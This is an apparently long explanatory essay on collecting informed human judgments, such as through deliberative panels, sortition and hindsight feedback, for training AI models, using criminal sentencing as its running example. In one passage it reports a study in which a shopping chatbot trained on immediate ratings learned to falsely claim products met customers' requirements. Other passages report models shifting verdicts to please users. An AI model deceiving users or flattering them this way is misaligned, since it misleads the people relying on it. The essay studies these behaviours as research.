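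Mistakes did more damage on close calls. Reversing the clearest 30 percent of choices changed which answer Wu's smaller model preferred in 23 percent of test pairs, while reversing the closest 30 percent changed it in 40 percent. Real raters are presumably most likely to make mistakes on close calls, so experiments with purely random errors may make reward models look more robust to errors than they are.

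Errors that raters share are worse than independent ones, because they don't cancel. Suppose that only 35 percent of people would prefer the harsher answer if they knew that the burglar in a case was 17 and had no record. The prompt leaves out those facts, so 30 percent of the others choose the harsher answer too. The recorded share is then 54.5 percent (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.3), and the harsher answer leads by 0.18 in log-odds when it should be behind by 0.62. With 100 raters, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, and we might suspect that the result was a fluke. With 10,000 it would be about 1 point, and we would be confident, wrongly, that most informed people prefer the harsher answer.

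Statisticians can estimate how reliable each rater is and give the better ones more weight. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these methods but argue that no single correction suits every kind of bad rating. For example, a non-attitude should be thrown out, while a constructed preference may call for a better question. Methods that judge raters by how well they agree also handle shared errors badly. If nearly everyone imagines the same violent burglar, the few who know about the real one will disagree with the rest and look unreliable.

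If the aim is to predict people's verdicts, the gap between descriptive and normative labels is a shared error of this kind. Balagopalan and colleagues averaged the answers of 20 people per item in each condition, and the gap remained. Asking 2,000 people would have measured the gap more precisely but would not have made it smaller.

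## How can informed judgments be collected and used in training?

More ratings won't correct a mistake that raters share, so developers who want informed judgments have to change how they collect them. They can give raters more facts, get them to think longer, choose them differently, let them deliberate, or ask for something other than a choice between two answers. Researchers and companies have tried all of these methods, though rarely together, and only some trained a model on the judgments they collected.

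### Showing raters the facts and the consequences

A developer could start by giving raters the case file, so that they know details such as whether the burglar was 17 or 40. But a 4,000-word file takes about 17 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, compared with a minute and a half for the average prompt and two answers in Anthropic's public rating data. Raters would get through less than a tenth as many comparisons in an hour, unless they used one file for several pairs of answers.

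The rater still has to guess what each punishment would achieve, because the case file ends before the punishment begins. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such guesses are a weak point of ordinary training, because the answer being rated can influence them. For example, if an answer includes the claim that three years in prison will put the burglar off crime for good, the rater may prefer that answer just because they believe the claim.

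One proposed method is *hindsight feedback*, in which a model simulates what the user does after reading an answer and what happens as a result. The rater sees this outcome before rating the answer. The simulation doesn't rely on the answer's claims, so the model that wrote the answer gains nothing by making them up, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

The researchers tested this mainly on a shopping chatbot. The chatbot had information on whether each product met the customer's requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but the customer had to ask for it. When trained on immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to claim falsely that products met the requirement. Two hundred people then used either this chatbot or one trained with hindsight. They rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, and those who had bought a product found out whether it met the requirement. Then everyone rated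 the chatbot again.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. However, a larger language model standing in for customers supplied all the training ratings, and people tested only the finished chatbots.

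The effect of a prison sentence is harder to simulate than whether a television has 8K resolution, because what three years in prison does to a simulated burglar depends on the model's assumptions about deterrence. If the simulation shows raters one burglar who left prison and broke into another house, they may blame the sentence for what was partly bad luck. It would be fairer to tell them how many of 100 similar burglars reoffended after each sentence, with a source they can check. Raters would still have to judge what the burglar deserves, which even perfect hindsight wouldn't settle.

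Raters can also judge whole policies by their results. In studies of organ transplants, participants usually choose which of two patients should receive an organ. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, think this confuses means with ends. They showed people two imaginary national systems for allocating hearts and asked which had the better results. For example, one system might gain 9.7 years of life per donor, while the other might gain 10.4 and have fewer deaths on the waiting list, but provide fewer transplants for patients from poor areas.

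Each system had six such results. The researchers assumed that a person scores a system by adding them up, each multiplied by a weight:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Here x is a result on a common scale from 0 to 1 and w is how much the person cares about it. Every answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the program picks the next question to narrow down the rest. The 26 people who finished needed about 40 comparisons on average, ranging from 17 to 74. The average weight was 0.37 for years of life gained, 0.28 for survival on the waiting list, and only 0.04 for the distance a heart travels. Each person then answered ten more questions, and their weights predicted 76 percent of the answers.

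The researchers averaged the weights and trained an allocation program to score well under them. In a simulation using American records from 2019, the program reached 95 percent of the best possible score, compared with 66 percent for the current American system. The program had an advantage because the score was based on the same weights it was trained on. But it also did better than the current system on five of the six results taken separately, all except distance. The participants came from academic communities and were too few to represent the public or even transplant patients.

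This method would suit some concerns about punishment that single cases can't reveal. Someone who wants similar burglars to get similar sentences could compare two sentencing policies by how much sentences vary, how many burglaries occur and how many prison places each policy needs. A retributivist would want to include the share of burglars who get what they deserve, but nobody can calculate that without first deciding what burglars deserve. The short formula is also limited by its simplifying assumption, but Zilberstein and colleagues prove that without some assumption of this kind, finding the best policy can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of results.

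### Reasons, interviews and second thoughts

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes the largest recent attempt by a developer to collect reasons along with ratings. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which opinions differ. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their ranking, and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave. The model and the participants agreed about 80 percent of the time, and disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

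OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed that participants wanted the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI staff adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest, without asking the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

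The answers could therefore influence OpenAI's models only through the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. OpenAI also released the answers as a public dataset. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged each prompt without weighing trade-offs, and that a deeper method would need to give them more context and time to deliberate.

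Asking people for reasons doesn't guarantee that they think carefully, since people can defend choices they never made. In the heart study, the 13 people who wrote explanations were somewhat more predictable than the whole group, perhaps because they took more care. But language models given those explanations predicted these people's answers no better than the six weights did. Written reasons may be more useful for spotting a misunderstanding than for predicting the next choice.

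An interviewer can ask people why they gave their first answer. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should answer three divisive questions, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked what they would pay attention to when choosing a good answer. Some participants first wanted the AI to quote the Bible against abortion. On reflection, they cared about whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience, and about her own relationship with her faith. Many participants said the interview had clarified their values.

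A chatbot can interview thousands of people at little cost, but it may influence their answers. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, warn that after a long conversation with an AI it is hard to separate what people wanted from what they merely accepted. A developer could check for this influence by having two chatbots interview similar groups with differently worded questions and comparing the answers.

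The cheapest way to collect reconsidered judgments is to ask raters again later. Some answers change even without new information, so developers should compare raters who have received it with others who haven't. If a third of the answers change in both groups, the new information probably did little. The shoppers' second ratings are easier to interpret because those who had used the honest chatbot barely changed theirs. Participants also drop out between repeated sessions, as they did in the kidney study.

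### Public panels and random selection

Developers have sponsored deliberative polls about AI since at least 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on one about generative AI that Stanford University ran with Meta. It had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. In November 2025 Stanford held another with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India deliberated online. They were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but more open to it if the user had to approve the final step.

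Outside academics and two non-profit organisations checked the briefing for balance and accuracy. That protects participants from slanted facts, but whoever sets the questions still decides what participants discuss. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) presents the results as guidance on what people expect from AI agents. Neither Meta nor Stanford reports training a model on these results.

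Public bodies can use such results without training a model. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 study in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado deliberated on Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms and were compared with control groups. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs international consultations called Global Dialogues. Its *Democracy and AI* reports that Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes were among those that used the results to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. A few hundred informed judgments can be used to test a model but may be too few to train one.

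Researchers can use smaller groups to hear from people who would be few in a national sample. In STELA, published in 2024, Google DeepMind researchers held focus groups with four American communities, including African American and Latino participants, and turned the discussions into rules for chatbots. The Habermas Machine, another DeepMind project from that year, did involve training a model, but the model was trained to write statements that a group could agree on, rather than to learn the members' opinions. Members wrote down their opinions, the model drafted a group statement, the members criticised it, and the model revised it.

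This kind of mediation reduces the need for human moderators but still takes a lot of each participant's time. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) propose having AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. That would save nearly all the time, but the people would not have learned or weighed anything themselves, so the result would be a prediction of their informed judgment.

Choosing raters more carefully costs much less than having them deliberate. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) chose raters by *sortition*, the random selection used to fill citizens' assemblies. From the 1,394 people who had rated answers in PRISM, they drew a panel of 145 that matched American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They trained some small Llama models on the panel's 5,737 comparisons and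 others on all 57,750. GPT-5.2 judged the models' answers to 3,000 questions against 75 rules that a separate sample of Americans had helped write. It preferred the largest panel-trained model to the corresponding model trained on all the comparisons 62 percent of the time, although the panel supplied only a tenth of the data.

The researchers also tried keeping all the raters but counting each in proportion to their chance of being drawn. They prove that this gives the average training target over all the panels the lottery could produce:

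average target = (1/145) × (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ)

Here π is a rater's chance of selection and L is the model's average penalty on that rater's comparisons. GPT-5.2 preferred this version to the unweighted version only 52 percent of the time, though we might expect it to do about as well as the panel if a representative mix of people were all that mattered. Since the researchers drew only one panel, its success may be partly due to the particular 145 people in it, only 56 of whom were in the United States.

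The panel also gave the same kind of quick ratings as everyone else in PRISM, so sortition changed whose first reactions the model learned from but did not make those reactions better informed.

### Principles and the reasons behind them

The 75 rules came from a project that Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, ran at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. They asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. After removing duplicates, irrelevant suggestions and offensive ones, they had 275 statements. A program sorted the voters into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

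score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

They kept statements scoring above about 0.72. A statement supported by 95 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other would score 0.76 and pass. A statement supported by 98 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller would score 0.49 and fail, even though more than 70 percent of people support it overall.

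The researchers trained one model on the resulting constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on a test covering nine kinds of social difference, and did equally well at language and mathematics. This remains one of the few cases in which a developer has used public input to train a language model.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that such a process is still a kind of majority rule, although it praises written constitutions for being easier to understand and debate than the choices of anonymous raters. The scoring rule partly addresses this objection, because a large group can't simply outvote a smaller one. But it protects a minority only if the program can identify the group from its distinctive votes. It also excludes proposals that the groups disagree on, so one about how long burglars should spend in prison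 would probably fail. The voters received no briefing on the issues and didn't discuss them, so the constitution is closer to a well-designed poll than to an informed judgment.

The statements that survive the process can be vague. Edelman and colleagues cite "The AI should be fun" as an example, and point out that a model given broad principles has to interpret them afresh in each new situation. Researchers also know little about how closely models follow individual principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated it.

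Klingefjord and colleagues tried to keep more of the detail. After the interviews, participants saw pairs of values that others had expressed and said whether a person would become wiser by moving from one to the other in a given situation. The researchers combined the answers into a *moral graph*, a network whose arrows point from one value to another that people consider wiser in that situation. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled those women as experts. About 89 percent of participants called the result fair, even when their own value didn't rank highest. The researchers left training a model on the graph to future work.

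*Full-Stack Alignment*, which shares all three of the moral graph's authors, argues more generally that developers should record why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values. For example, suppose two people want a burglar to serve three years, one to deter other burglars and the other because he deserves it. A list of preferences would record the same answer for both. If their reasons are recorded too, a model can learn that evidence about deterrence matters only to the first person. Edelman and colleagues concede that such approaches are still mostly theoretical and have few working examples.

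### Which results reached a model

The table lists what happened to the judgments in the main projects.

| Project | People who judged | Use of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | A language model in training; 200 people in the test | Trained chatbots |
| Zilberstein and colleagues | 26 people from academic communities | Trained a program that allocates hearts in a simulation |
| Sana and colleagues | 145 of PRISM's raters | Trained small language models |
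| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 Americans | Trained a language model |
| OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Revised the Model Spec and released the data |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 Americans | Published a moral graph |
| Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Published findings for companies |

The projects that trained a model mostly relied on quick ratings, votes without a briefing, or simulated people. The projects where people learned and talked the most published their findings as advice. No project has yet trained a model on judgments people reached in a deliberative poll and checked whether it behaves differently from one trained on quick ratings.

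### A quick panel and an informed panel

A test could begin with a user's question: "A man has been caught burgling a house for the third time. What sentence would be fair?" One candidate answer recommends three years in prison, and the other a suspended sentence with drug treatment and compensation for the victim.

The organisers would invite randomly selected adults to a paid day of discussion until 540 had agreed to come. They would then randomly assign 400 of them to a quick panel and 140 to an informed panel. If people chose their own panel, the informed panel would fill up with those most interested in crime, and nobody could separate the effect of the day from the opinions its members already held.

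| | Quick panel | Informed panel |
|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 140, in 14 groups of ten |
| What they receive | The question and both answers | The same, plus the case file, a briefing, experts and discussion |
| Time per person | 20 minutes | 8 hours |
| Comparisons per person | 10 | 10 |
| Pay at £15 an hour | £2,000 in total | £16,800 in total |
| Pay per comparison | £0.50 | £12 |

The case file would describe the burglary, the man's record and circumstances, and how the victims said the burglary had affected them. The briefing would cover the usual sentences for burglary, how many burglars reoffend after each kind of sentence, what prison costs, and the case for punishing people because they deserve it. A defence lawyer and a victims' organisation could each write a version and correct the other's errors. Seven groups would get one version and seven the other.

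After the discussion, each member of the informed panel would choose between the two answers privately, so nobody had to go along with the group. They would then do the same for nine other burglars, using short files they had not discussed. The quick panel would see only a one-line question for each of the ten burglars.

Suppose 66 percent of the quick panel and 50 percent of the informed panel chose prison for the first burglar. People who have talked together tend to answer alike, so 140 of them provide less information than 140 strangers. If the correlation within groups is 0.05, groups of ten increase the variance by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. The margin of error on the difference is then:

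1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 400 + 1.45 × 0.50 × 0.50 / 140) ≈ 0.11

A gap of 16 points is larger than the margin of 11, so chance would be unlikely to explain it. If the true gap were 16 points, a study of this size would detect it about four times in five. To detect a gap of 5 points just as reliably, each panel would need about 1,800 people. The comparison between the two briefings would have a margin of about 20 points, so it could detect only heavy steering.

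The difference between the panels' judgments matters for training only if reward models trained on them also differ. The researchers could train one reward model on the informed panel's 1,400 comparisons and another on 1,400 of the quick panel's. They should also train a third on a different 1,400 quick comparisons, then have all three score answers about burglars who were not in the training data. If the two quick models differ from each other as much as either differs from the informed one, the informed panel has added nothing that the reward model could learn. It would be a finding whether the informed model favoured prison more often or less often than the quick models.

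The researchers would also have to decide which prompt to store with each informed rating. The model could learn how the details affect the sentence if they stored the whole file, but with only the one-line question, it might learn to treat every burglar as if he had this man's addiction. To address this, they could pick the ten cases at random from court records, so that their facts are typical. The panel could also compare both answers with a third that asks the user for more details, which many informed people might prefer when the question is so short.

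### Cost, time and minority views

At £12 a comparison, informed judgments cost 24 times as much as quick ones, before paying for moderators, experts and a venue. A developer would not need to replace all its quick ratings with informed ones, though. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model predict most preferences and used true labels for only the 20 percent of comparisons where they would help most. That closed 75 to 86 percent of the gap in accuracy between training on predicted labels alone and training on true labels alone. If informed judgments supplied the same 20 percent, the panel's 1,400 comparisons could support a set of 7,000, at an average of £2.40 each. But the preferences in the training experiments belonged to invented people with written profiles. A model might be worse at predicting how real people's opinions change after a day of discussion.

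Pay and random invitations only partly solve the problem of who can spare a day. A nurse on shifts or a single parent may decline any reasonable payment. The organisers could offer childcare and evening sessions, and put the quick question to those who still decline. If their answers resemble the quick panel's, their first reactions probably weren't unusual, though they might still have responded differently to the discussion. Quotas for age and education wouldn't show whether the people who declined had different views, because two people of the same age and schooling can hold opposite views on prison. People drop out even of short tasks. Those who abandoned the heart study left after about eight comparisons on average.

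Minority views can be lost when a panel's judgments are used to train a model. Halpern and colleagues explain that with unlimited data, the usual reward model ranks answers by how often they would beat a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 45 of 100 panellists prefer prison, 40 prefer supervision and 15 prefer a short sentence with treatment. Both larger groups rank the short sentence second, and the 15 rank prison second. The short sentence then beats prison by 55 to 45 and supervision by 60 to 40, so it gets the highest score although only 15 people ranked it first. A compromise may be a sensible default for a chatbot, but the scores alone don't show that 45 people would have chosen prison. Developers who keep the full split and the reasons can train a model to describe the disagreement when a user asks what the public thinks.

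It is uncertain how well a few thousand judgments would generalise. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to generalise from rated answers to new ones, from the prompts raters saw to new prompts, and from the raters to everyone else. The sortition study is encouraging, since 5,737 comparisons changed how a model answered 3,000 new questions. But the models in that study had no other post-training, and in a finished chatbot the effect of the same comparisons could be weakened by everything else it had learned. The shopping chatbot trained with hindsight also became more truthful on general tests, which suggests that training for honesty in one setting can improve honesty well beyond it.

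People's preferences about severity for one crime may not hold for others. If a model learned from burglary cases that informed people prefer milder sentences, and applied this to sexual assaults on young children, it would misrepresent the jurors in Victoria, most of whom did not want a milder sentence than the judge's in such cases. An informed panel therefore needs to consider several kinds of crime, and the test should include at least one that was left out of training. If the model does badly on that one, the developer will need another panel.

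## Can a model reach an informed judgment by its own reasoning?

Developers could avoid paying for panels if a model could do the same work. A capable model has been trained on more case law and criminology than a panel could read in a day. It can ask for facts that a one-line question leaves out, and weigh the reasons on each side before it answers. If a model can do the panel's work, its judgment need not be based on the angry comments in its training text, just as a judge can read newspaper coverage of a case without basing the sentence on it.

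### How a model can reconsider its first answer

A model that has to answer "Are the courts too soft?" in one word can base its answer only on the question and its training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps first. If those steps include research on deterrence, or the point that the question doesn't specify a crime, the model predicts its answer from that text as well. But training also influences what the model includes in those steps, so a slant from training can enter there too.

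A model can also criticise its own drafts. In Anthropic's original version of Constitutional AI, the model drafted an answer, criticised it against a written principle and rewrote it, and was then trained on the rewritten answers. Suppose a draft recommends five years for a burglar because people are sick of crime. Applying a principle of fairness, the model could object that the recommendation is based on the public's mood rather than on facts about this burglar. However, the same model writes both the draft and the criticism, so it may miss the same things both times.

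Several copies of a model can also hold a discussion, with one speaking for the victim and another for the defence. Copies share their training, so they probably share many errors. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average of n copies is as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.9, ten copies are about as informative as 1.1 independent opinions.

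Using different models would bring more variety than asking one model repeatedly. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row on 96 percent of personal disputes, while pairs of different models agreed on an average of 71 percent.

### What developers ask for

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers to rely on a model's good values and judgment rather than strict rules, because rules followed rigidly can defeat their own purpose. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model less predictable and harder to evaluate. It favours clear rules where mistakes would have severe consequences or where individual judgment may not be robust enough. Prison sentences arguably meet both conditions, so this reasoning may count against leaving them to Claude's judgment.

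OpenAI puts more emphasis on not taking sides. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages models to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda. A model following that advice might explain the arguments for prison and for treatment without choosing between them.

### The same dispute in different words

If a model reaches its verdict by weighing the facts, rewording the facts shouldn't change the verdict. To test this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, had one model rewrite them in 11 ways, and had four others judge who was at fault. They also varied the instructions for a smaller set. The four judging models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. The table gives the average share of verdicts that changed.

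| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to shift the blame | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict, instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the dispute | 55.0% |

In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him.

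The format also affected how harsh the models were. They blamed the narrator alone in 38 percent of cases when they had to give a verdict first, but in only 9 percent when they received the dispute without instructions. Without instructions, they gave no verdict in 21 percent of cases. A user who wants advice may therefore get a much milder answer than a researcher who demands a verdict. Another model sorted the free-form answers into categories, and two people who checked a sample agreed on the exact category only 66 percent of the time. They agreed on whether the narrator was to blame 89 percent of the time.

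Four older reasoning models still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the format changed, not much less than the other models did. Verdicts were also less stable in disputes where the models rechecked their conclusions. Hard cases probably prompt more rechecking, so this doesn't mean that rechecking made the verdicts less stable.

### Tests on newer models

Newer models seem to be less affected by rewording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 moral scenarios with reasoning switched on and off. (For Gemini 3 Flash, "off" meant the lowest available setting.) Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of these pairs.

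Turning on reasoning changed only 1 to 9 percent of verdicts. It more often changed the ethical theory the model named as its basis, in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios. The first verdicts may already have been sound, or the models may have used the added reasoning to find new justifications for them. Some models reasoned very little. Claude averaged 33 tokens of reasoning, about two short sentences, compared with 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

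Reasoning may make models more even-handed. Another ten scenarios each came in three versions that differed in details such as a person's race or occupation. DeepSeek-V3.1 treated the versions differently in three of the ten scenarios without reasoning and in one with reasoning. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 went from two to one, and the other models stayed at one. These counts are too small to establish whether reasoning helps.

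*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 1.35 million trials on ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Huang asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed that action. A consistent model that answers yes to one question should answer no to the other. On a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, which means it answered no to nearly every question.

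GPT-5.6 Luna scored −0.08 on this test, which is close to unbiased. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their order, Luna showed a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. A model with this bias might affirm that three years is a fair sentence for a burglar, and then affirm the same of six years.

More reasoning reduced Luna's bias to 0.22 and brought Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero. Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting. However, models don't always reason even when asked to. Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99 percent of trials at its low setting.

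Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words while another model recorded which option they chose. These decisions closely tracked the models' numerical ratings of the same options, with a median correlation of 0.87. This suggests that models have fairly stable judgments that a forced yes or no can distort. It doesn't contradict the 55 percent in the Reddit study, because the models there weren't asked to decide. Both results suggest asking a model for a decision but letting it choose the words. Stable judgments can still be crude, though, and Huang's 20 dilemmas were so well known that the models may have seen them in training.

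### Openness without deference

A good reasoner changes its mind in response to a good argument, but not just to please the person arguing. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a receptive tone, which acknowledges the other person's view, from deference, which changes the verdict to suit them. In the study, models judged disputes from the same Reddit forum twice, once as the poster told them and once in a neutral third-person version. A case scored 1 if the model blamed the poster more in the neutral version, 0 if it blamed them less, and 0.5 if the verdict was the same.

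GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged between 0.47 and 0.50, so they did not favour the person telling the story. But changes in opposite directions cancel out in this average. If 12 percent of verdicts became harsher and 12 percent milder, the score would still be 0.5 (0.12 × 1 + 0.12 × 0 + 0.76 × 0.5). The models could therefore be impartial on average and still as unstable as those in the earlier Reddit study.

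Asking Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56, so it began to side with the poster. When it wrote its answer first and then revised only how it expressed the verdict, it scored 0.48. A chatbot could likewise reach its view first and then revise how it expresses it, so that it explains a suspended sentence kindly to a burglary victim without changing its view to please them.

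The study didn't test whether a good argument changes a model's verdict. Researchers could test this by telling a model either that the burglar had returned everything he took, which should affect the sentence, or that the user feels very strongly about burglary, which should not.

### Principles that models followed and ignored

If a model's own values are in doubt, a legislature could give it principles to apply. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025), a discussion paper from Bonn, tested this on 41 dilemmas, most of them about whether to sacrifice some people to save more. Without instructions, three OpenAI models chose the sacrifice 64 percent of the time on average, and people 52 percent. The researchers then told the models to treat human dignity as absolute, to balance it against the number of lives saved, or to save as many lives as possible. The table shows how often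 the two newer models chose the sacrifice.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Dignity is absolute | 70% | 13% |
| Balance dignity against lives | 89% | 73% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% |

GPT-4 largely ignored the absolute rule, while o3-mini, a reasoning model, followed it. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, often refused to choose. Engel and colleagues conclude that o3-mini did not respond to the instruction to balance. This finding matters more for sentencing, because a judge usually has to balance several aims rather than apply one absolute rule. But the instruction didn't specify how much weight to give each side, so 73 percent could be a reasonable balance.

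The gap between models and people is also hard to interpret. Some of the human answers came from a website where visitors click through trolley problems, so they were probably first reactions. A model that reached an informed judgment might well disagree with them. All three models are also now old. In the punishment game too, reasoning models came closer to people overall but still punished more than people did.

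### What a model may do better than a panel

A model's clearest advantage over a panel is knowledge. Many Tasmanian jurors still got basic facts about sentencing wrong after receiving a booklet. A model can look up the facts for every case, but someone has to check its legal sources because models sometimes invent them.

The ability to examine many cases thoroughly may matter as much. The informed panel in the last section would need a full day to consider one burglar's case. A model can read a 4,000-word file on each of a thousand burglars without tiring or rushing the last few.

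It can also compare those thousand cases with one another, which would help people who care about equal treatment but can't say what any single sentence should be. This depends on every case having the same format, because the format can greatly affect a verdict. Consistency can also spread a mistake. A model that overestimates the deterrent effect of prison will do so in all thousand cases, while the errors of different judges may partly cancel out.

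### What reasoning cannot supply

Reasoning needs a starting point for what matters. Suppose a model scores two sentences for a burglar from 0 to 10. Prison gets 6 for giving him what he deserves and 4 for preventing further crime, while treatment gets 3 and 8. If w is the weight on desert and 1 − w the weight on prevention, the model prefers prison when

6w + 4(1 − w) > 3w + 8(1 − w), that is, when w > 4/7 ≈ 0.57

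Criminological research can correct the scores for prevention, but it can't set the weight w. If the model learned that weight from angry comments or quick ratings, raw opinion could still determine the verdict even if the model reasoned flawlessly about the facts.

Models do seem to start from different moral assumptions. In Madur's study, Gemini 3 Flash labeled about 59 percent of its answers utilitarian, meaning based on consequences. GPT-5.5 used that label for about a third of its answers and more often appealed to duties. These labels are the models' own descriptions and may not match how they reached their verdicts.

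Anthropic leaves the question partly open. In a passage quoted in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the company hopes that Claude, like people, can act ethically without first resolving the hard philosophical questions. This approach is reasonable for everyday advice, where most ethical traditions agree, but less helpful when people disagree about how much it should matter what someone deserves.

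Legitimacy is a separate problem. Engel and colleagues cite research in which people preferred a human judge even when they knew a machine was more accurate. They also argue that a democratic legislature, not a model's designers, should choose the values that courts apply. Even if the public writes a model's principles, the model still decides how to apply them to a particular burglar. Members of a panel chosen by lot can at least say that anyone might have been chosen. This objection is strongest when a model sentences someone and much weaker when it gives a user its opinion.

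### When quick ratings set the standard for reasoning

A model's reasoning may also inherit the faults it should correct. Suppose raters compare two pieces of reasoning about a burglar, and a developer trains a reward model on their choices. If raters prefer reasoning that reaches the same conclusion as their first reaction, the main model will learn to reach that conclusion too, with better arguments. A second model that grades the reasoning is no more independent if similar ratings shaped its standards. Self-criticism has the same weakness, because the critic's idea of fairness also comes from training.

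Raters reward things other than sound judgment. Isley and colleagues showed 200 people pairs of replies that reached the same verdict on a dispute. Rewriting a human comment in a more receptive tone raised its quality rating by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale. They also cite earlier work in which people gave higher ratings to advice that blamed the user less. The people users complain about don't rate the answers, so this bias could make a model lenient towards its users and harsh towards those people.

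In mathematics, a proof checker can reject a bad argument even if raters like it. No check is as decisive for prison sentences, but some don't depend on quick ratings. Researchers can compare a model's claims about deterrence with published studies, or change a detail of a case that shouldn't matter and see whether the model recommends a different sentence.

Tests of moral reasoning itself are harder to design. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) argues that existing tests mainly check whether models match human judgments. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the reasoning process as well as the outcome. A model might still pass by imitating good reasoning without understanding it. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) call this the facsimile problem.

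Developers could provide the missing check on verdicts by comparing the model's judgments with those of an informed panel, which they would keep out of training. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 66 percent of a quick panel and 50 percent of an informed one choose prison for a burglar. If the model chooses prison in 65 of 100 attempts, its reasoning has probably brought it no closer to informed judgment. If it chooses prison in 51, the reasoning may have helped, though developers would need many such cases to rule out luck. They would also need new panels from time to time, because adjusting a model until it matches one panel's answers in effect trains it on those answers, and that panel can then no longer serve as a test.

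The panel could be wrong too. If the model's verdict differs from the panel's and the model's reasoning includes a fact that the panel overlooked, the organisers can give that fact to a new panel and see whether its members reach a different verdict.
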